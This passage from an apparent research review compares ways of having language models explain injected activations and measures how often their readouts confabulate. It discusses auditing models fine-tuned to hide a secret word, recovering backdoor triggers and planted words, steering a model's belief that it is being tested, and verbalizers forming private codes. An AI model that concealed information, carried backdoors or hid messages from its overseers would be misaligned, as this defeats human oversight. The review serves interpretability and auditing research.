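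|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

When the bias dominates, the readout has the trained format but contains little information about the feature. As the input grows, the capitals disappear, and much of the accuracy is eventually lost too. At the best of six scales, this adapter was 60.7 percent accurate, compared with 61.8 percent for a normal one.

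The bias also supplies content. When Pepper and colleagues injected a vector of zeros, so that the model received only the bias, a Goodfire-trained adapter led it to write that the assistant was listing options. With a topic-trained adapter, Llama-3.1-8B wrote about "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and Qwen-2.5-14B named the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. These outputs were fluent and specific even though the original vector contained no information. An adapter can thus give a model a new default answer, which may show up whenever the activation contains little the model can use.

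On Gemma-2-9B, an adapter trained on one kind of vector mostly doesn't help with the other. This is evidence against the idea that the bias mainly makes vectors readable, because then the adapter should help with both kinds.

| Training data | Adapter | Hit rate on SAE features | Correct topic found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | scale and bias | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| SAE features | full-rank | 37.0% | 0.4% |
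| Topic vectors | scale and bias | 17.1% | 46.9% |
| Topic vectors | full-rank | 16.5% | 81.3% |

Without any adapter, the hit rate on SAE features was 28.5 percent, so both topic-trained adapters in the table made those readouts worse. One likely reason is that they push the model to name an encyclopedia topic even when the feature represents something else, such as a pattern in code. Transfer was better on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first version of the paper, the topic-trained scale-and-bias adapter had hit rates of 41.1 and 49.7 percent on the two SAE collections, compared with 23.4 and 34.7 percent for the full-rank one. Each of these figures is the best of six noisy scores, so they are probably somewhat too high.

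The kind of training data also affects which part of an activation the model reports. On the two-step questions, an adapter trained on SAE features found the middle step in only 66.4 percent of cases, and many of its readouts described the current token instead. Such a readout may be true, but it describes a different part of the activation.

Another comparison suggests the same thing. A single adapter trained on features from all 32 layers had a hit rate of 65.7 percent, slightly better than the 64.7 percent of 32 adapters trained on one layer each. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the bias may act as a general soft prompt instead of correcting a shift specific to each layer. But SAE features, rescaled to length 1, don't include the average activation or typical length of their layer, so the adapters had few such shifts to correct. Pepper and colleagues also mention that the result may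 mean directions keep their meanings across layers.

The loss of a bias trained alone, with no input vector, would show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the style and common subjects of labels. Pepper and colleagues don't report this baseline, and they don't measure whether corrected vectors are closer to token embeddings than uncorrected ones. The 85 percent figure therefore combines improvements in style with improvements in reading the vector.

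A constant bias produces the same readout for every topic, so it can't identify topics by itself. In retrieval tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, the scale-and-bias adapter ranked the correct topic first 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent for the untrained method and 52.6 percent for the full-rank adapter. By this rough measure, the scale-and-bias adapter achieved about a sixth of the full-rank adapter's gain over the untrained method on Qwen, and somewhat more than half on Gemma. The rest of the gain required changing directions relative to each other, as one would expect if middle-layer activations need translating before the embedding layer can use them.

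A better instruction could produce even the part of the improvement that a scale and a bias achieve. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) left the injected vectors uncorrected and gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a prompt that included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model then detected 39.9 percent of injected concepts, up from 0.3 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information its answers gave about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.2.

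Learned vectors can have large effects of this kind too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a single bias vector trained on 400 concepts raised Gemma3-27B's detection of new injected concepts by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer for the model, so that it only had to name the concept, the gain was 21.9 points. They found a general "yes" direction in the vector and concluded that its main effect is a more assertive style of reporting. The vector also roughly halved the length of the model's answers on two reasoning benchmarks and made the model less likely to acknowledge a hint that had changed its answer.

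*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) added two learned vectors to the ordinary input embeddings of a frozen vision-language model, so there was no foreign activation to correct. The model's accuracy on a set of questions about images still rose from 27.7 to 76.1 percent, above the 68.6 percent it reached with eight worked examples in the prompt. The researchers attribute the gain partly to a shared answer format and say the vectors mainly elicit answers the model already holds. A large gain from a learned bias is therefore weak evidence that the original input was unreadable.

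The evidence suggests that much of the bias's effect on the loss comes from instructing the model, while the improvement from richer adapters on topic vectors fits the mismatch explanation better. But all of these adapters learned from labels, so even a matrix could partly instruct the model and partly correct the mismatch.

### Maps fitted to activations instead of labels

A correction that never sees a label can't learn what an answer should look like. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already used such maps in Patchscopes. They ran the model on 10,000 passages of text and recorded pairs of activations from an earlier layer ℓ and the final layer L. Linear regression then gave the matrix A and bias b that minimize

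the sum of ‖Ah(ℓ) + b − h(L)‖² over all passages

The map learns only what an activation from layer ℓ tends to become by layer L. Its bias accounts for the difference between the average activations of the two layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted the model's next token without training a map. They injected the unmodified activation at its own layer in a prompt that showed several tokens being repeated. From layer 10 onward, this predicted the token better than the learned map did in all four models they tested. The comparison somewhat favors the prompt method, because it uses the model's remaining layers and the map skips them. Still, a suitable prompt and an uncorrected vector were enough to recover the prediction in most cases.

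They also fitted maps from a smaller model's activations to those of a larger model in the same family. The larger model recovered the smaller one's next-token prediction with a precision of up to 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia, and injection into its early layers worked best. In the Vicuna family, the 13B model generally described people and places from the 7B model's activations better than the 7B model did. The map made the smaller model's activations usable in the larger one without any training on descriptions. But the larger model may also know more and write better, so we can't attribute the better descriptions to the map.

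*Vector-ICL* (2024) extends the idea to vectors from outside language models. It reports that a linear projection is often enough for a model trained only on text to use these vectors, although time series and graphs may need a nonlinear projection.

Kielian and colleagues separate direction from length most clearly. Without a map, Qwen3-4B's token embeddings left Gemma-3-4B at chance on the test of physical reasoning, even though their average length was right. With the linear map that kept Gemma's score near normal, the vectors worked just as well on that test at about two-thirds of their natural length. On a second test, the shorter vectors lowered the score by about three points. Shrinking the vectors to length 1 reduced every version to chance. A vector can therefore fail because of its length alone, but correcting the length does little for one that points in the wrong direction. This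 is consistent with the small gain Pepper and colleagues got from scale alone.

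## Explainers trained on injected activations, and inputs they were not trained on

Researchers can also leave the vector unchanged and train the explainer until injected vectors are an ordinary input. Any improvement could come from practice at describing activations or from injected vectors no longer being unusual inputs, so testing a trained explainer on a kind of vector missing from its training data is more informative. The explainer has already learned to describe activations, so if its readouts get worse, either it can't process the new vector properly or the vector doesn't contain the answer.

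### Training on questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the basic method behind activation oracles, in 2024. Their training data are conversations in which an instruction tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. They inject activations from a conversation into the explainer and ask a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the answer from the instruction, so they can fine-tune the explainer to make that answer more probable.

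Karvonen and colleagues kept this objective but used about a million examples from three tasks.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant's instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | a free-form answer |
| Questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive | 336,000 | yes or no |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | the words just before or after the activation's position |

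Context prediction needs no labels because the source text next to the activation provides the answer. In one test with Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 training examples and used 60 percent of them for context prediction. The oracle trained on this mix did better on most tasks than one trained only on the other two kinds of data. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

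The vectors also came from different depths, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the target model. In the yes-or-no tasks, the token position varied as well, because the oracle generalized poorly when the activation always came from the same position. This suggests that an oracle adapts more to the particular vectors in its training data than to injected vectors in general.

The questions used to train the oracle also matter. Bauer and colleagues argue that many LatentQA questions are about prompt details that the activations may not contain, which could teach the oracle to guess. They replaced these questions with ones about the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

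The largest single gain in Bauer and colleagues' recipe, 0.066, came from better conversational data. That data also changed the vectors, because the new activations came from text the target model had written itself. When they made that change only to the context-prediction data, the gain was 0.03. So training on activations like those in the tests probably helps, but better questions seem to help more.

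### Training by reconstruction

NLAs don't need anyone to know the right answer, only how closely the reconstructor's estimate ĥ matches the original activation h. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer that h came from, with a learned linear map and bias at the end. Researchers measure its success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

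Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both parts as unmodified copies of the target model, training was unstable and the verbalizer wrote the nonsense described earlier. They therefore began with a supervised warm start, which taught the verbalizer to produce Claude's summaries of truncated texts from the activations at the end of those texts, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

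The next stage was reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes the better descriptions more probable, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer from straying too far from readable text. The reconstructor continues to train on the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

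Before training, the verbalizer produced nonsense, which is direct evidence that injecting a middle-layer activation at the embedding can disrupt a model that hasn't been trained on such inputs. But training on the vectors didn't by itself make the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as FVE rose. The verbalizer had learned to pass on information from the vector without learning to express it in English.

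If unfamiliar input were the main limit on a trained verbalizer, more training on injected activations should keep improving its readouts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on all their tests of the readouts rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some scores kept rising, but the readouts became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique lay behind the answer to a math problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the readouts may drop facts of little use to the reconstructor in favor of more useful ones, a problem that more exposure to activations wouldn't solve.

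Training on injected activations carries over to other tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions, and these outperformed a plain copy of the model given the same fine-tuning. It was often about as effective to first train the model on a simpler task, reproducing the words before the activation. But after two or three million examples of that task, the models ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the preceding words instead. Training on injected vectors can give an explainer a new default answer, much as the bias in an adapter can.

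### Activations from fine-tuned models

Auditors often want to examine a fine-tuned version of the model the explainer was made for. The usual test, called Taboo, uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on the original Gemma-2-9B and applied it unchanged to 20 such models. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, versus 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

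An oracle trained only on the LatentQA data named the word 4.4 percent of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6 percent when it received only those from the token at the start of the assistant's turn. The target models were equally unfamiliar to the oracle in both cases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning made the activations unreadable.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far fine-tuning moves activations and how much worse an unchanged NLA reconstructs them. They defined the shift as the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the same position, divided by the typical spread of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual difference between unrelated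 sentences. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE across 20 Taboo models for each original model.

| Original model | Shift, prompts asking for the word | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
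| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

The largest shift came with the largest loss of FVE, as the off-distribution hypothesis predicts. But the size of the shift explains only part of the loss, since Llama's NLA lost 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift and the others lost at most 0.10. Qwen's NLA reconstructed activations from the fine-tuned models better than those from the original model, perhaps because the fine-tuned models' activations vary less and are easier to guess.

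A drop in FVE also doesn't show that the verbalizer failed, because the reconstructor has to produce an unfamiliar activation too. In the secret-word tests by Torrielli and colleagues, which used the same four original models, unchanged verbalizers named the word at 14 to 27 percent of all positions, so even the Llama readouts often contained the fact an auditor would want.

All of these fine-tunes are light, training only a small add-on to the weights. Two other kinds of light fine-tuning, one on harmful advice and one on a more human tone, didn't significantly change FVE for Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen2.5-Coder's developers trained it on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code, and its reconstructions were so poor that Blasi Núñez and colleagues consider the original NLA unusable for it.

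### Differences between activations

A difference between two activations is less like a natural activation than an activation from a fine-tuned model is, because the subtraction removes what natural activations share, as it does with concept vectors. Blasi Núñez and colleagues argue that differences are probably off-distribution for an NLA for this reason. Here, m denotes the shared part of an activation and d denotes the part that depends on the input.

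Their first experiment avoided this problem, although they don't describe it that way. They combined activations for single words as in the well-known analogy "king minus man plus woman gives queen":

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman) = m + d(king) − d(man) + d(woman)

One copy of m remains. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the readouts at the word's own position contained the expected fourth word 80 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never contained the subtracted word. Associations with one of the added words can't explain this, because even when the readouts of the third word alone ("king" in this example) never mentioned the expected word, the readouts of the combined vector contained it 77 to 82 percent of the time. An NLA can therefore read a vector that no text produced, at least if the vector keeps the shared part.

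The second experiment subtracted the original model's activation from a Taboo model's activation for the same prompt, which should remove m. For most of the Taboo models, the readout for at least one position included the secret word, but the average rate over all positions was low. For seven models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues held back for testing, it was 9.2 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and 5.9 percent with Gemma-3-12B. The verbalizers also often produced "book", and less often "song", regardless of the secret word.

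More training on such vectors helped one of the two NLAs much more than the other. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning on word combinations and on differences from six other Taboo models. This raised the rate on the held-back models from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma. In most comparisons, Qwen's readouts named the other models' secrets less than 2 percent of the time, so the verbalizer hadn't simply learned to list more nouns.

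It is harder to say how much of the gain came from familiarity, because the training also rewarded any description that contained the expected word. After training, Qwen's readouts included the secret word more often but had less about hints and secrecy, so the verbalizer had at least partly learned which contents of the vector to report.

Activation oracles also work to some extent on activation differences. Karvonen and colleagues gave them the differences between an original model and versions fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The average grade was about 2 out of 5, meaning that an auditing agent using the oracle's answers found the topic but not that the advice was harmful. This matched the grade of a method that needs tuning for each task. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally outside the topic, so a higher grade may not have been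 possible.

In a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found average grades of 3.18 for a newly trained oracle, 2.67 for the NLA, and 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models. The NLA's readouts usually opened with a description of genre and format, such as a "blog-style article tone", and mentioned the topic only in passing. The agent reading them mistook the recurring format for the main finding. The NLA learned to open this way from training on ordinary text, and it still does so when the input is an activation difference that does not come from an article.

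### Steered activations and averages

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its behavior. A steered activation is less unusual than a bare difference, because a natural activation still makes up most of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from the idea that it was being tested, using a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. On all six evaluations, the NLA's readouts mentioned testing more often after steering toward the idea and less often after steering away from it. This held even on question sets where the model never mentioned being tested.

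Bazzani and Mossing steered Qwen3-8B toward 58 concepts at layer 12 and read its activations with an NLA trained on layer 24. The NLA got better at naming the concept through most of its training, even though that training included no steered activations. Training on natural activations evidently helps with this kind of unfamiliar input.

Averages over many tokens are unfamiliar in another way. Writing a description for every token of a long transcript is very expensive, so Bazzani and Mossing tried describing a whole stretch of w tokens at once. They scaled each activation to length 1 and took the mean:

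h̄(w) = (1/w) · (h₁/‖h₁‖ + … + h_w/‖h_w‖)

The effect of averaging depended on how widely the information was spread through the text. In Taboo, the secret word is easiest to read at the start of the assistant's turn, and the success rate fell steadily as the window grew. In another test, Qwen had invented a fact because a tool was broken, and signs of the invention were present throughout the false passage. The readouts revealed the invention more often as the window grew, until it extended beyond the passage. An average can therefore be easier to interpret than a single natural activation, even though it is less familiar to the explainer.

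We can see how much of the loss came from unfamiliarity by comparing explainers that receive the same averages. Bazzani and Mossing trained a multiscale NLA on single positions for 75 percent of its examples and on averages of 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions for the rest. At wide windows, it found secret words and steered concepts better than an NLA without this training. Averaging removes the same information for both, so lost information can't explain the difference. Some loss from dilution remains, because training can't restore a signal that has become too weak to detect.

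The multiscale NLA did about as well as the other NLA on single positions in most tests. It did better on Taboo, but Bazzani and Mossing don't know why.

### Activations from other layers, and from several at once

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on layers that were not in the training data. The oracles answered yes-or-no questions about a text well when given activations from 33 and 66 percent of the target model's depth, but much worse at 0 and 10 percent. The researchers say the likely causes are that these early layers are unfamiliar to the oracles and contain less of the relevant information.

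Results can also differ greatly between layers the explainer was trained on. On the tests with hidden secrets, activations from 75 percent depth gave worse results than those from 50 percent, although the oracles had trained on both. Sometimes a layer the explainer wasn't trained on works better than the one it was. For six of the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing's layer-24 NLA revealed the secret more reliably when it received an early-layer activation. It also named concepts added at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing chose the six Taboo models because they showed this pattern, so it isn't typical of Taboo. In these cases, which layer contains the information seems to matter more than whether the explainer was trained on that layer.

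An independent reproduction of the NLA recipe tested a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on activations from all 28 layers. The reconstructions were reasonably close to the true activations from about layer 10 to layer 25. At the first two layers and the last one, they were no closer than reconstructions from descriptions of other texts. Rescaling every activation to the typical length at layer 20 changed almost nothing, so length doesn't seem to have been the problem.

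However, the published NLA method already scales every activation to the same length before injecting it. If the reproduction kept this step, the extra rescaling couldn't have had any effect. The reproduction's write-up doesn't make clear whether it kept the step, so we can learn little about length from this test. The score is also an imperfect measure of the descriptions, because the reconstructor had learned to produce layer-20 activations and could fail to reconstruct a layer-5 activation even from a good description.

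Explainers can also receive several layers together. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on a stack of 28 activations, from layers 8 to 35 at one position, while the reconstructor rebuilt only layer 24. This NLA was better at detecting early steering and the secrets that are easiest to read in early layers, and about as good or better on the other tests. Bauer and colleagues found a similar benefit for activation oracles. Reading layer 22 of Qwen3-8B instead of layer 18 raised the oracles' average score by 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together raised it further.

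Giving the explainer activations from more positions can also help. For example, when Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A poor answer from a single activation may therefore reflect missing information, even when the activation is like those the explainer was trained on.

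The extra positions also make text inversion easier. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that received 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below this NLA's 0.8. As an alternative, Bazzani and Mossing used a learned attention step to condense the activations from all earlier positions into a single additional vector. This made the readouts better at revealing a book's historical period but changed little else.

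### Activations from another model family

An explainer for one model family often can't take a vector from another family without a map, because the vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Karvonen and colleagues cite two studies in which a model explained a different model's activations. In one, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, models explained their own computations better than other models did. But the explainers had been trained on the other model's activations, so the result doesn't show how well an explainer works on a model family it wasn't trained on.

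The NLA couldn't be used on Qwen2.5-Coder, even though that model has the same architecture and origin as the one the NLA was made for. Using it on a model that started from different random weights would presumably be even harder, at least without a fitted map like those in *Patchscopes*.

### Arbitrary directions

The most general test is to give an explainer any direction in the residual stream. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model that writes an example text x for a direction v instead of describing it. They inject v into a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and reward the copy with

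s(v, x) = the largest cos(v, h_t(x)) over the tokens t of x

where h_t(x) is the activation that the unmodified model produces at token t when it reads x. The training directions were natural activations and SAE features.

They compared this model with an NLA on steering vectors, which the new model had never received in training. Some vectors were differences between the average activations for texts with and without a concept, and others were optimized to steer a model toward some behavior. A judge model received eight texts for each vector and chose among ten possible concepts.

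| Explainer | Concept vectors | Behavior vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to write activating examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Untrained copy | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The concept vectors are differences, so they should lack the shared part of natural activations, like the differences between fine-tuned and original models. Yet the NLA did very well on them, so losing the shared part is not enough to make a vector unreadable. The low scores on secret words are probably due more to how weakly the difference represents the word and how exact the answer must be. A judge with ten options can choose correctly if the texts are roughly about the right topic, even if many details are wrong.

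A direction's content also affects how well the trained model can describe it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave Qwen small add-ons, each with one direction that detects a trigger in the input and another that makes Qwen write planted words. The trained model named the trigger from the detection direction in 69 percent of its texts when the trigger was an ordinary word such as "Norway", but never when it was a three-digit code. It recovered the planted words from the output direction in 85 percent of texts for add-ons with word triggers. It had trained on neither kind of direction. It also read the planted words from activations at layers 50 and 62, although its training used only layer 42.

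For about 11 percent of SAE features, none of eight texts activated the feature. The failures were concentrated among rare features and those that depend on position. The model failed on 29 percent of features for lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of features for topics. The model was trained on SAE directions, so unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the failures. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction may not determine the context in which such a feature activates. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should have trouble with the same features, but nobody has tested this.

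### Which shifts do the damage

Trained explainers work well when the target model has been lightly fine-tuned or moderately steered, and on layers near those they were trained on. They can also identify a broad concept in a direction that no text produces. But they fail when the target model has been extensively retrained, and they perform poorly on very early layers. They still work on wide averages of activations and on activation differences from fine-tuning, but less well.

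The wide averages provide the clearest evidence that unfamiliarity itself reduces accuracy, because extra training improved the readouts while the information in the vectors stayed the same. But the explainer may have learned what text to produce for an average as well as how to process it. In many other cases, using a different token or layer mattered as much as familiarity did.

Most of these tests count how often a readout contains a known answer. An explainer that names the secret word and adds three false details still passes, so passing on a new input doesn't mean that the rest of the readout is true.

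## False readouts when the injected activations are familiar

Trained explainers make many false claims even about activations from the model and layer they trained on. By the end of training, an NLA verbalizer has received hundreds of thousands of these activations at the same placeholder in the same prompt, so they are familiar input. If it still confabulates, unfamiliar input can't be the whole cause.

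Unfamiliarity could still be part of the cause, because training may not fully adapt an explainer to injected vectors. If so, false claims should become rarer with more training, and two explainers trained similarly on the same kind of activation should be about equally accurate. For NLAs, the evidence goes against both predictions.

### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on text similar to its training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each readout into claims, checked them against the source text and sorted them by how specific they were. For a passage on Korean historical records, a claim that it is about the Joseon dynasty counts as a theme, a historical figure's name as an entity, and an alleged quotation as a detail. About 64 percent of the themes were correct, compared with 28 percent of the entities and 24 percent of the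 details.

Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. In one case the NLA's explanation included the false claim that the text referred to "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. The passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. An explainer that gets the dynasty right has evidently used the injected vector, and its prior could easily have supplied the title of a famous chronicle. But a mismatch might also blur a vector's details and leave its theme intact, so this pattern doesn't show whether the prior or a mismatch caused the errors.

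Lek and colleagues measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Their claim-checking judge must quote the source text when it marks a claim as supported or contradicted. It doesn't count predictions about upcoming text or claims about hidden computation. A second judge sees only the readout and answers questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment or tense.

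| NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the readout they fill | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

Most claims in these readouts lack support, yet they contain a lot of correct information. The second judge could also use them to pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. An explainer whose processing had broken down could hardly produce readouts this useful.

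The percentages of bad claims aren't comparable with the figures for Claude, because the judges differ and because a claim can be unsupported without being false. The texts came from classification datasets, and at least one of them is a single short sentence. The end of such a sentence may be somewhat unfamiliar to an NLA trained on web documents. But the same problem appeared in the study that tested false warm-start summaries, where an ordinary NLA for Qwen2.5-7B described new texts from the same web collection it had trained on. Claude judged only 7.6 percent of the NLA's claims plausible, even with instructions to be lenient.

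### More practice doesn't make the claims more accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected training to reduce confabulation, because deleting true claims from a readout hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. They took this to suggest that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly.

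Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and reported that confabulation rises as reconstruction improves. The correlation between FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The index at training step t is

I(t) = ½ · [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

where R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and D is the number of writing defects per readout, such as repetition, unfinished sentences and statements that conflict with each other. Both are relative to their values after the warm start, so I(0) = 1.

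This index exaggerates the disagreement between the two studies. The share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points and ended at around 80 percent, so it started at roughly 70 percent or more, and its ratio R(t)/R(0) can't have risen much above 1.15. Writing defects rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per readout and ended at about 1.4 to 1.6, so D(t)/D(0) was probably close to 2 or well above it by the end. Most of the increase in the index therefore comes from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found. Also, two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

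A smaller disagreement remains, since the share of bad claims rose in the open models. The ordinary NLA in the false-summary study also got worse, with plausible claims falling from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. The choice of summarizer doesn't explain the decline, because that study's warm start used summaries by Claude, as the original recipe does, while Lek and colleagues used summaries by a Qwen model. The open models are probably much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6, and the amount of training and the definition of a false claim also differ. We can't tell from these designs which difference matters. Still, standard reconstruction training didn't clearly make the claims more accurate in any of these runs, whereas the off-distribution hypothesis would predict that it should.

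Over the same period, the verbalizers got better at conveying specific facts about each text, even as their claims became less reliable. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" Without a readout, the judge could only guess between two options. With readouts from after the warm start, it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 60 to 67 percent, and with readouts from later in training, about 68 to 82 percent.

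### Claims that the reconstruction reward tolerates

A single false claim in a readout may not affect how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction often stayed the same. For a released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, as few as about 2 percent of the specific claims affected the reconstruction. Training is unlikely to remove a false claim that doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

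Other false claims may help the reconstructor. In experiments with synthetic data, where the true content of each activation was known exactly, Dingeto found that standard training consistently produced private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstruction depends on. Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, a false phrase can become a signal for something true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes and found little evidence of them. Rewording a readout, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly. But a wrong name or an invented book title would mostly survive all three changes, so the test can't rule out codes that use such details. The researchers also found that deleting a false claim related to the text hurts reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, which fits the idea that some false claims act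 as hints.

The false-summary study shows how little the reward requires. Its summaries were false but still related to the text. For example, one summary of an advertisement about Latin American textile art claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA from these summaries and another from ordinary ones, using the same model, layer and training procedure.

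| Warm-start summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Both verbalizers had the same training on the same kind of activation and became almost equally good at reconstruction, yet one made plausible claims about ten times as often as the other. Familiarity can't explain that difference, because the researchers changed only the summaries. At the end of training, 99.3 percent of the claims from the NLA with the false start were still implausible.

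Reinforcement learning does remove some kinds of bad text. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," and the sentence disappeared from the readouts within the first 12 percent of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up part of a 150-token limit. The same pressure doesn't remove false claims that change with the text, because they can carry information.

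A less worrying explanation for the high FVE is that Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it had to make everything else up, and these words are especially useful for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The rest of a readout may therefore contribute little to the reconstruction. If so, the false claims aren't a code, but a good reconstruction still isn't evidence that they are true.

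### True information that earns no reward

The standard reward also ignores some true information. Lek and colleagues show this for activations of length 1, which NLAs use. If the true activation is H and the reconstructor guesses a vector u, also of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2H·u. Suppose a readout is compatible with several activations, and their mean is μ. The best guess points in the direction of μ, and gives

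lowest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The reward therefore depends only on the mean of the compatible activations, even when the reconstructor is perfect.

Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Without a readout, the mean is zero and the error is 2. A readout that truthfully describes the activation as horizontal rules out up and down, but right and left cancel, so the mean and error don't change and the readout earns no reward. A readout that narrowed the options to right and up would be equally informative, since it also rules out two of the four, but it would earn a reward because the mean would be (0.5, 0.5) and the error would drop to about 0.59.

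Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the readout, and asks it to remove the noise:

x = aH + bε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains. Suppose the activation points right, b/a is 0.6, and the noisy copy divided by a is (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. Without a readout, the best estimate is a compromise of about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The readout "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), the error drops to 0.01, and the readout earns a reward. Its advantage, summed over all the noise levels Flow-NLA uses, is about log 2, the information gained by ruling out half the options.

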